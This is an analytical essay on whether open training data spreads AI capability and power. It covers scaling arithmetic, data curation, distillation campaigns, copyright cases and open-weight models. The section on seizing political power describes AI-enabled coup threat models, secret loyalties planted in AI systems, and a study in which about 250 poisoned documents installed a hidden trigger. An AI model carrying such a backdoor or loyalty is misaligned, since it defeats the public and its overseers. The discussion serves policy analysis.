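The United States had not adopted tiered controls of this kind by mid-November 2026, judging by the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The country has no overarching biosecurity law, but it has enforceable rules for handling certain dangerous organisms and toxins, along with guidance, funding conditions and voluntary standards.

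In July the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for some dangerous experiments. The policy covers work to create a dangerous organism first designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This approach is closer to the National Academies' advice than to Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal. The difficulty of drawing a line has already come up. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter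 regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

A second policy, which the White House released on 5 November, applies when a digital design becomes a physical object. Anyone with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. The policy covers suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily the developers of biological models.

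Other American proposals would make biological data easier to use. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, urges Congress to give researchers a single point of entry to high-quality data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, calls federal biological data "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and proposes one tiered set of access rules for all agencies. Officials already standardising data under such a system could also mark the small part that needs protection.

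Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if Congress doesn't act, the NIH should write the first rules, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Those rules would apply mainly to scientists the NIH funds. Even a law that covered every American laboratory would not be enough in the long run, because a laboratory abroad could publish the same kind of data for anyone to download. Bloomfield and colleagues think the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

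## How far better data can stand in for compute

Chip controls and a data commons conflict only to the extent that good data lets developers use less compute. A developer with few chips can use them all for useful training if it has enough text, and better text improves its model more per operation. Text written by a stronger model also lets the developer benefit from someone else's chips. In public experiments, better text has reduced the compute a model needs by a factor of about two to twelve, depending largely on the text researchers compared it with.

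### How much text a model needs

Pretraining a language model takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in proportion, which developers usually summarise as about 20 tokens for each parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3D², so a developer with a hundred times as much compute needs only ten times as much text.

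This rule minimises only the compute used for training. A company that expects to run its model billions of times will often train a smaller one for longer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that frontier developers exceed the rule by up to a hundred times. The right-hand column below assumes 400 tokens per parameter, a moderate version of that practice.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 400 per parameter |
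|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 6 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 258 trillion |

A corpus of two trillion tokens, about the size of Common Corpus, is enough to train a model with up to 100 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 400 tokens per parameter, it is enough for a model with only five billion parameters, using 6 × 10²² FLOP.

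Developers can stretch a corpus by repeating it. According to *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian model, repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes. Four passes over two trillion tokens would supply eight trillion. Under the 20-token rule, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the largest suitable training run would be sixteen times bigger than with one pass, at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

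The universities in the earlier example, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 3.2 trillion tokens if they accepted a large model that was expensive to run. Two passes over an openly licensed corpus of two trillion tokens would be more than enough. For a company with 10²⁷ FLOP, the same corpus would supply only about 3 percent of the tokens needed under the 20-token rule, and less than 1 percent at 400 tokens per parameter.

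Developers who don't insist on open licences can get much more text. *UltraX* (2026) describes RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text with about 30 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the 20-token rule. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the Japanese *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a target of about 20 trillion. An extremist sect is unlikely to worry about copyright, so the size of a lawful commons mostly helps developers who obey the law and adds little to proliferation beyond what scraped text already makes possible.

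The formula also helps when comparing models. Qwen3 8B beat the models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on the Common Pile, but its developers used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twenty times the compute of Kandpal and colleagues' larger run. Some of Qwen3 8B's advantage therefore came from compute, regardless of how good its data was.

### What better curation has gained

A compute-equivalent gain means little without a baseline and a scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats it as a function f(C), where C is the compute used with the old method. The improved method matches the old method's performance with C/f(C) operations. If the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is five, for example, the improved method needs only 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

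Two open datasets from 2024 became the usual points of comparison. The DataComp-LM project (DCLM) compared new and older web corpora and reported a tenfold gain for its own. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a language model grade web pages for educational value and kept the best. The blog post *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* puts FineWeb-Edu's saving at about a factor of eight in tokens, and therefore in compute for a model of fixed size. It also reports 7.7 times faster training with the later BeyondWeb, which was made by rephrasing web pages. Each figure depends on which older dataset the developers chose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the older corpora in the DCLM study were within a factor of three of one another, at scales of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

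Patel and Han compared the effects of data and training recipes more systematically. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public corpus, then trained small models on combinations of the two with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the same switch in recipes.

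The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, had about nine billion tokens, more than the six billion or so that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs under the 20-token rule. The twelvefold gain therefore probably came from better text rather than more text. The gains from data and from recipes were also mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A good public corpus should therefore help even a developer whose training methods are several years out of date.

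For a government worried about the next release, the relevant baseline is the best corpus that anyone can already download. Recent gains over that baseline are smaller:

- Nvidia trained models with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens from different corpora. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the high-quality part of its own Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tests, against 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu.
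- The team behind *CuraWeb* (2026) beat DCLM by 1.82 percentage points after training on 200 billion tokens, and kept its advantage up to one trillion.
- The method in *OPUS* (2026) chooses which text to use at every step of training. With 30 billion tokens it often matched or beat models that had trained on twice as many, a gain of about two.

Patel and Han's results suggest that better data yields a gain of about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, public curation would take about four years to achieve the fivefold gain in the earlier example. A single release that improved on the best existing corpus by a factor of five would be exceptional.

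Private progress may be faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that better software and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of the improvement to data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise thinks better data has mattered far more than most recent changes in algorithms. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. If the best data is private, publishing equally good data would help followers much more than the public record suggests.

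How good a dataset looks also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a varied corpus that includes scientific papers, patents and code, did much worse than OpenWebText. They suspect that their tests, which use ordinary English prose, measured little of what the Pile adds. A large average gain from better data is therefore weak evidence about gains in hacking or virology. A model could learn a dangerous skill very efficiently from a corpus that produces mediocre results on these tests.

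Curation probably helps small models more than large ones, because small models have less spare capacity for bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a curator kept the best tenth of a 30-trillion-token corpus, those three trillion tokens would suit a run of up to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a frontier developer would have to repeat them dozens of times. Patel and Han expect this repetition to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

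Some of the compute that better data saves a developer has already been used by someone else to prepare that data. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with 70 billion parameters would use about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to read and rewrite a trillion tokens. A developer with a compute budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could download the rewritten text without using its own chips to produce it. Officials who counted only the developer's training run would miss the compute used for the rewriting.

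### Small sets of worked reasoning

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can take very little compute. Training a model with 30 billion parameters for five passes over 1,000 solved mathematics or programming problems, each with 5,000 tokens of reasoning, would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three hours on one advanced chip. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 600,000 times as much compute.

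Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. That figure covers the whole change, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A small set of examples may provide only part of the gain. The resulting models also take much more compute to run, so the developer saves on training but needs more chips afterwards.

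A thousand example solutions cannot replace pretraining, because they contain too little information to teach a whole field. They work best when the model already has most of the necessary knowledge. However, a developer can download such a model, and a threshold on training compute would almost certainly not cover the fine-tuning.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model on the useful answers. The answers may include the teacher's reasoning or the steps it took when using software. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and only 3 percent of the training compute. This saving of about thirtyfold is available only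 to a developer with access to the teacher, because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion, or 0.2 percent of Llama 3's pretraining corpus, so distillation evidently does not need text on the scale of the web.

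Anthropic had extended its accusation to seven Chinese developers by September. One campaign it attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the developers allegedly bought transcripts of other customers' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this method harder to stop than querying the model directly, because the buyer never has to open an account.

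That same month, three American security agencies issued a joint warning, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six developers and described distillation as the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it. Their advice to American companies had three parts:

1. Detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance.
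2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share information about suspects with other model developers and with cloud companies.

The second measure could harm a customer whom a company wrongly suspected, and the customer might never learn why the answers had got worse. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

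The agencies say DeepSeek used several American models to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after the original R1, so it could have helped train only later versions. This doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it makes the list poor evidence of how much distillation contributed to the original R1.

American developers also learn from Chinese models, which they can do lawfully when the weights are open. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

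Nobody has a good public estimate of how much distillation narrows the gap between leaders and followers. The agencies say it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, but give no figure for either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published accusations do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The available comparisons mix several causes:

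- In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Something other than compute must have helped these companies stay competitive, but it could have been talent or published research as well as distillation.
- DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable Llama model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about eleven, with many caveats. The American agencies consider DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data.
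- Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United States acts against distillation and restricts chips, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both pressures apply at once, so the figure can't isolate the effect of either.

A follower that relies on distillation also depends on its teacher's progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can develop with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that got most of its gains from distillation would soon slow down too, whereas one with good data and chips of its own could keep going.

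Distilled text can also become open data. If somebody published millions of a frontier model's best answers, its developer could not retrieve them, even by closing every fraudulent account. Curators who wanted to keep such text out of a commons would have to check where synthetic text came from as carefully as they check licences.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Making training cheaper for everyone does not necessarily help followers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can achieve more with the same budget.

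The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so a student could afford work that had required a research budget four years earlier. But the same improvements also let the richest developers train classifiers that nobody could have built before.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and a group with very little compute. As training gets cheaper, the large investor discovers a new capability first, followed by the smaller company and then the group. By the time the others reach it, the investor has moved on to a more advanced one. The analysis assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that nobody uses another developer's model. Pilz and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on models that learn from less data,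 so it suits a data commons well.

Relaxing those assumptions can change who benefits. Leaders may increase their spending faster than followers or keep their best methods private, either of which would widen the gap. The gap would narrow if performance reached a ceiling, because leaders would have little left to gain and cheaper training would mainly help everyone else. This happens, for example, once a model recognises handwritten digits almost perfectly. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz conclude that governments should watch the largest developers most closely and prepare for others to reproduce their discoveries.

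### A leader and a follower

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would need to get the same result from ordinary public data. Suppose a leader has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, a follower has 10²⁴, and a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁴. Suppose also that someone then publishes a corpus with a compute-equivalent gain of five.

| Situation | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Does the follower reach the capability? |
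|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | No |
| Both gain fivefold | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | Yes |
| The leader already had equivalent data | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 200 | Yes |
| The leader gains fivefold and the follower twofold | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 | No |

As with the universities and the sect, a fivefold gain takes the follower past the threshold whether or not the leader gains too. If both gain, the release would do just as much harm in the eyes of an advocate of chip controls. An advocate of competition would get less than she hoped for, though the follower's customers would have a better product.

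If the leader already had equivalent data, its chips supplied only 2 × 10²⁶ of its effective compute and its data supplied the rest. Publishing such data reduces its advantage to a factor of 200, the ratio between the two developers' chips. Open data can remove only the part of a lead that comes from better data, so the lead from having more chips remains.

The example simplifies reality. Like the earlier example, it applies the same gain to every skill. It also assumes that the capability appears at a precise amount of compute, that both budgets stay fixed, and that both developers use the corpus equally well. Finally, it requires the follower to train from scratch, when it might instead download a model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

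A thousandfold lead in compute also doesn't mean a thousandfold lead in ability. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), in *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance*, describes research at the university that modelled a leader whose spending grew 3.6-fold a year and a "meek" developer who always spent $1,000. The gap in how well their models predicted text grew at first and then shrank, because each additional unit of compute improved the leader's model by less. The researchers were unsure whether this would hold for models trained on synthetic data, or in contests where a small advantage decides the winner. If it holds, the leader's remaining advantage in the example may matter less than the ratios suggest, but the follower still reaches the dangerous capability.

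### Gains that appear only at large scale

Defenders of chip controls can reply that the last row of the table is the realistic one, because the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute. There is good evidence of this for model design. Gundlach and colleagues trained both the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as they required better performance. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, they attribute a gain of 352 to the switch. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

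*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from experiments Josephson ran with Sanderson and colleagues. Three improvements that work at any scale gave their small model a combined gain of about 3.5 times. They estimate that improvements that work only at large scale have given gains of ten to fifty times or more. A government that kept followers below the necessary scale would deny them these larger gains, even if every research paper were public.

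This reply is much weaker for data. Both teams studied algorithms and did not test different datasets, and the direct evidence about data does not support the reply. Patel and Han expect careful curation to help small models most, and CuraWeb's advantage over DCLM held steady as training grew fivefold. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues think better data might change how quickly performance improves with compute, in which case large developers could gain more. No experiments near the frontier have settled this.

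A follower with 10²⁴ FLOP also has more than seventy times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used as their figure for 2023, which was about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It can already benefit from the transformer and from most other published improvements that work at that scale. The reply therefore holds better for someone with a few chips than for a well-funded sect or a small state.

Followers also don't have to discover the improvements they use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100 chips. Checking that an innovation still works in a very large model may take far more compute, which Barnett's figures often leave out. But once a large developer has checked an innovation and published the result, followers can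 use it without repeating the check.

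## Whether open data spreads power

Because open data can't take away a leader's advantage in chips, its value depends on the kind of power one hopes to spread. People who worry about concentrated AI use the word for at least three things:

- Market share is a company's portion of the sales of AI services.
- Control of the frontier is the ability to build the most capable models and decide who may use them.
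- The ability to seize political power is what a small group would need to take over a state with the help of AI, or to stay in office illegally.

Open data helps a newcomer most when data is the only thing it lacks. A startup with plenty of rented chips but no lawful access to legal commentary or medical records may gain a great deal from an open collection of them. A startup that has good text but too few chips gains little from another corpus of similar quality.

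### What developers pay for data

Large developers pay a lot for data, though much less than they pay for compute. The table below lists two licensing deals that The Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported in 2024. It also includes training environments, which are copies of websites or office software where a model practises tasks while a program scores the results. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed buying these environments on a large scale.

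| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's licence for News Corp's articles | $50 million, for five years |
| Google's licence for Reddit users' posts | $60 million |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $750 million, for two years |
| Training environments that Anthropic discussed buying | More than $1 billion |
| Microsoft's planned AI data centres, 2025 financial year | $80 billion |

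Microsoft's figure is not strictly comparable, because its data centres also serve customers. Even so, a developer that can afford frontier compute can usually afford data too. Developers have also shifted their spending from existing text to material made to order, such as answers that doctors and programmers write for companies like Surge AI. A commons built from old books and public documents contains little of this.

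Anthropic's settlement with authors is the largest of the payments to copyright owners. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 of them, and a judge approved the agreement in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Silicon Canals reports that the company is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

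A $1.5 billion settlement is much harder for some developers to afford than for others. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training would cost about $690 million for Grok 4, $92 million for GPT-5 and $8 million for Kimi K2.5. The settlement would be about twice the cost of training Grok 4 but nearly 190 times the cost of training Kimi K2.5.

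These figures leave out experiments, failed runs and salaries. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. A frontier developer could therefore afford a settlement of this size, but it might put a developer on Moonshot's scale out of business.

The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of lawful copies. Judge William Alsup had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of printed books. Buying 482,000 second-hand books at $15 each would cost about $7 million, plus the cost of scanning, which a well-funded startup could afford.

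That ruling helps a commons much less. Alsup accepted the scanning partly because Anthropic did not share the scans, whereas a commons exists to share copies. If other courts agree with him, any company that can run a scanning operation may train on recent books, while the shared corpora still depend mostly on books whose copyright has expired.

### Lawsuits and closed websites

Data is most clearly the limiting factor in specialised markets, where one company may own the best material. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose headnotes summarise the points of law in court opinions. The startup Ross Intelligence used thousands of these summaries to train a competing search engine, and Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Ross's fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win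 in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). This was the first ruling on AI training by an American appeals court.

Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the case, so even a victory would have come five years after it shut down. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright protection. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied the doctrine of merger, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. An open collection of case summaries would have spared Ross this dispute. The Common Pile already includes court decisions, but someone would have to pay lawyers to summarise them.

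The judges stressed that Ross did not make a generative model, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect people to test the court's reasoning in cases about chatbots. Lower courts have been more favorable to the makers of language models, though not consistently. According to a July summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), the judge in a case against Meta found that training is usually not fair use. Meta won anyway because the authors' lawyers had argued their case badly.

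The New York Times and other publishers are still waiting for a ruling on their claims against OpenAI, which cover 10.8 million works. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI has quoted twenty outside briefs in its support, including one from the US government. Several of them argue against the theory of market dilution, which holds that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing work even if it copies none of their sentences.

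Newcomers would benefit if OpenAI won, because they could train on lawfully obtained text without buying licences. If the publishers won, open corpora would gain an advantage over scraped ones, because training on open corpora would carry less legal risk. Licences would also become more necessary, which would favour the richest developers. Advocates who want both competition and payment for authors would probably have to argue for charges that rise with a developer's revenue.

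Website owners have also been closing their sites to crawlers, the programs that collect text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that supply common training corpora, including their robots.txt files, which tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Within a year, owners had restricted about 5 percent of the text in the C4 corpus and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

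The restrictions spread when Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. More than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, but Cloudflare can refuse to deliver the page. These barriers add to the disadvantage for latecomers that Frazier described.

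The effect on models may be smaller than these numbers suggest. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from websites that had opted out. Excluding this text hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, probably because other websites repeat most facts. Excluding major publishers did reduce their biomedical knowledge. As with Ross, the loss was greatest where a few owners hold specialised material.

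### Compute and customers

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves create meaningful competition. A few corporations control the scarce, expensive chips needed to build models and run them for many customers. They also benefit from economies of scale and control the software that makes the chips efficient. Preparing data also takes a lot of skilled labour, so a company that downloads a raw public corpus still has most of the work left to do.

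*Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), from the European think tank Open Future, largely agrees, and says that "openness can both challenge and enable the concentration of power". Open Future still wants open data, but with rules that make companies contribute to what they use and with public spending on compute.

A newcomer also has to find customers. Google can add a model to its search engine and Microsoft can add one to Word, while a startup with an equally good model has to persuade people to try it. A large customer base then produces private data that no commons supplies, because the company can see which answers people accept, correct or abandon. Some of the leaders' data advantage therefore comes from their market share, and publishing web text will not remove it.

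Open data can even strengthen a dominant company. Nvidia, which sells chips, publishes large training corpora, including Nemotron-CC. This free data benefits Nvidia because developers who spend less on text can spend more on hardware. Its releases may spread market share among model developers while making them more dependent on Nvidia.

### What remains when the data is open

Fully open models provide a rough test of whether private data is the main barrier, because their developers cannot rely on secret training data. If it were, these models should perform much worse than open-weight models trained with the same amount of compute.

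Comma is the model that Kandpal and colleagues trained on two trillion tokens from the Common Pile. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, after removing text from websites that had opted out. The table gives each model's training compute (C), estimated from its size (N) and number of training tokens (D) using the formula C = 6ND.

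| Fully open model | Compute (FLOP) | Open-weight model of similar size | Compute (FLOP) | How the fully open model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, 7 billion parameters | 8 × 10²² | Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Behind on most tests |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Qwen3 32B | 7 × 10²⁴ | About level in mathematics, behind in graduate-level science |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About level on general language tests, behind on harder knowledge tests |

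Apertus is the fairest comparison, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about the same number of tokens. With equal compute, the open corpus was good enough for ordinary language but weaker for difficult knowledge. That gap may have causes other than data. About 40 percent of Apertus's text was in languages other than English, which left less text on the subjects that English tests cover, and Meta had more experience with fine-tuning after pretraining.

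Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as a rival that used about six times as much pretraining compute. But some of the worked reasoning in its training data came from other developers' open-weight models, so it benefited from compute that the Allen Institute did not pay for. The result is good evidence that a public recipe can produce a strong small model, but weaker evidence that public human writing alone would have been enough to train one.

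None of these projects had close to the compute used to train frontier models. Apertus used about an eightieth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI had released two months earlier. Open data helped universities and a nonprofit approach the performance of commercial models of similar scale, but it didn't give them the compute to train a frontier model. Chips therefore look like a tighter constraint than data on who controls the frontier. Private data from experts and training environments probably matters too, but no fully open project has had enough compute to test how much.

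### Access through weights

Most people outside the leading companies who have a nearly frontier model have it because somebody published the weights. Using an index that combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

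Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The index may understate the lag, since developers can train on questions that resemble published tests. The comparison also covers only models with public scores, and a company may already be using a stronger one internally.

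Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which made many of the strongest open-weight models, do not publish their training corpora. OpenAI did not publish its corpus either when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Open data therefore does not explain why the lag is only four months. These companies assembled private corpora that were good enough, perhaps with the help of distillation.

Compute doesn't explain their success either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier. Better data and better algorithms must each account for part of the difference in compute. Moonshot had enough money and staff to follow GPT-5 closely despite a shortage of chips and the lack of a public data commons.

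Open weights have spread market share among companies that sell access to models, because any company with chips can offer the same model. Competition between these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers can also move the model to their own computers if a supplier raises its prices or changes its terms. But they still can't inspect the data it was trained on or retrain it from scratch.

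They also depend on the developer to keep publishing. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers. Alibaba likewise offers some of its Qwen models only through its own servers. Models people have already downloaded gradually fall behind. The best argument for a data commons is that if the companies stop publishing, a maintained corpus and open code would let others train a replacement, provided they could find the compute.

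### Seizing political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the most serious form of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They identify three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group take power without the soldiers and officials who might once have refused to help:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
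- Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, including military ones.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Access to training data hardly affects the danger from AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president who wants an obedient robot army needs the robots, the chips to run them and command of the forces that deploy them. Citizens would be no safer if they could download all of the robots' training data. Laws on how the military may use AI, and officials willing to enforce them, would protect people much more directly.

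Open data is more useful against secret loyalties, since outsiders could search a published corpus for planted material, but the search would be difficult. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 planted documents to give models a hidden trigger, whether the models had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than loyalty to a person, but an inspector would have to find a similarly small number of documents among billions. A plotter inside the company could also add the loyalty during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Inspectors would need the full training record and a way to confirm that the company had used it, and an open pretraining corpus does not provide these.

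Openness best addresses the danger of exclusive access. If courts, opposition parties and journalists can use models nearly as good as the government's, they have a better chance of detecting and resisting an attempted coup. A four-month lag might be tolerable when AI improves slowly, but it could be far too long if a group could use AI to speed up its own AI research or needed only a few weeks to take control. The group might also use a model that nobody outside it had heard of.

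People with the same model don't have equal power, because the number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have. If a government can run a million AI agents at once and its opponents can run ten thousand, the government has a hundred times as many agents even when both use the same model. Open weights also help people who want to overthrow a government by force, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing access to powerful AI among several independent bodies, which would avoid some of this risk because each body could be identified and held responsible.

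### A public data trust

Data alone may rarely give newcomers much power, but a government could combine it with bargaining power or compute. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) argues that the public as a whole might have a great deal of influence by threatening to withhold its writing, even though an individual has none because a few documents make almost no difference to a finished model.

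They propose a national trust that would collect text from the internet, along with the feedback that paid workers give to models, and license it to commercial developers. Trustees would have a legal duty to act for the public. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue into funds for artists and other contributors, much as Canada redistributes a levy on cassettes and CDs to musicians. The trust would also check that participating developers used no other training data, and could require them to accept audits.

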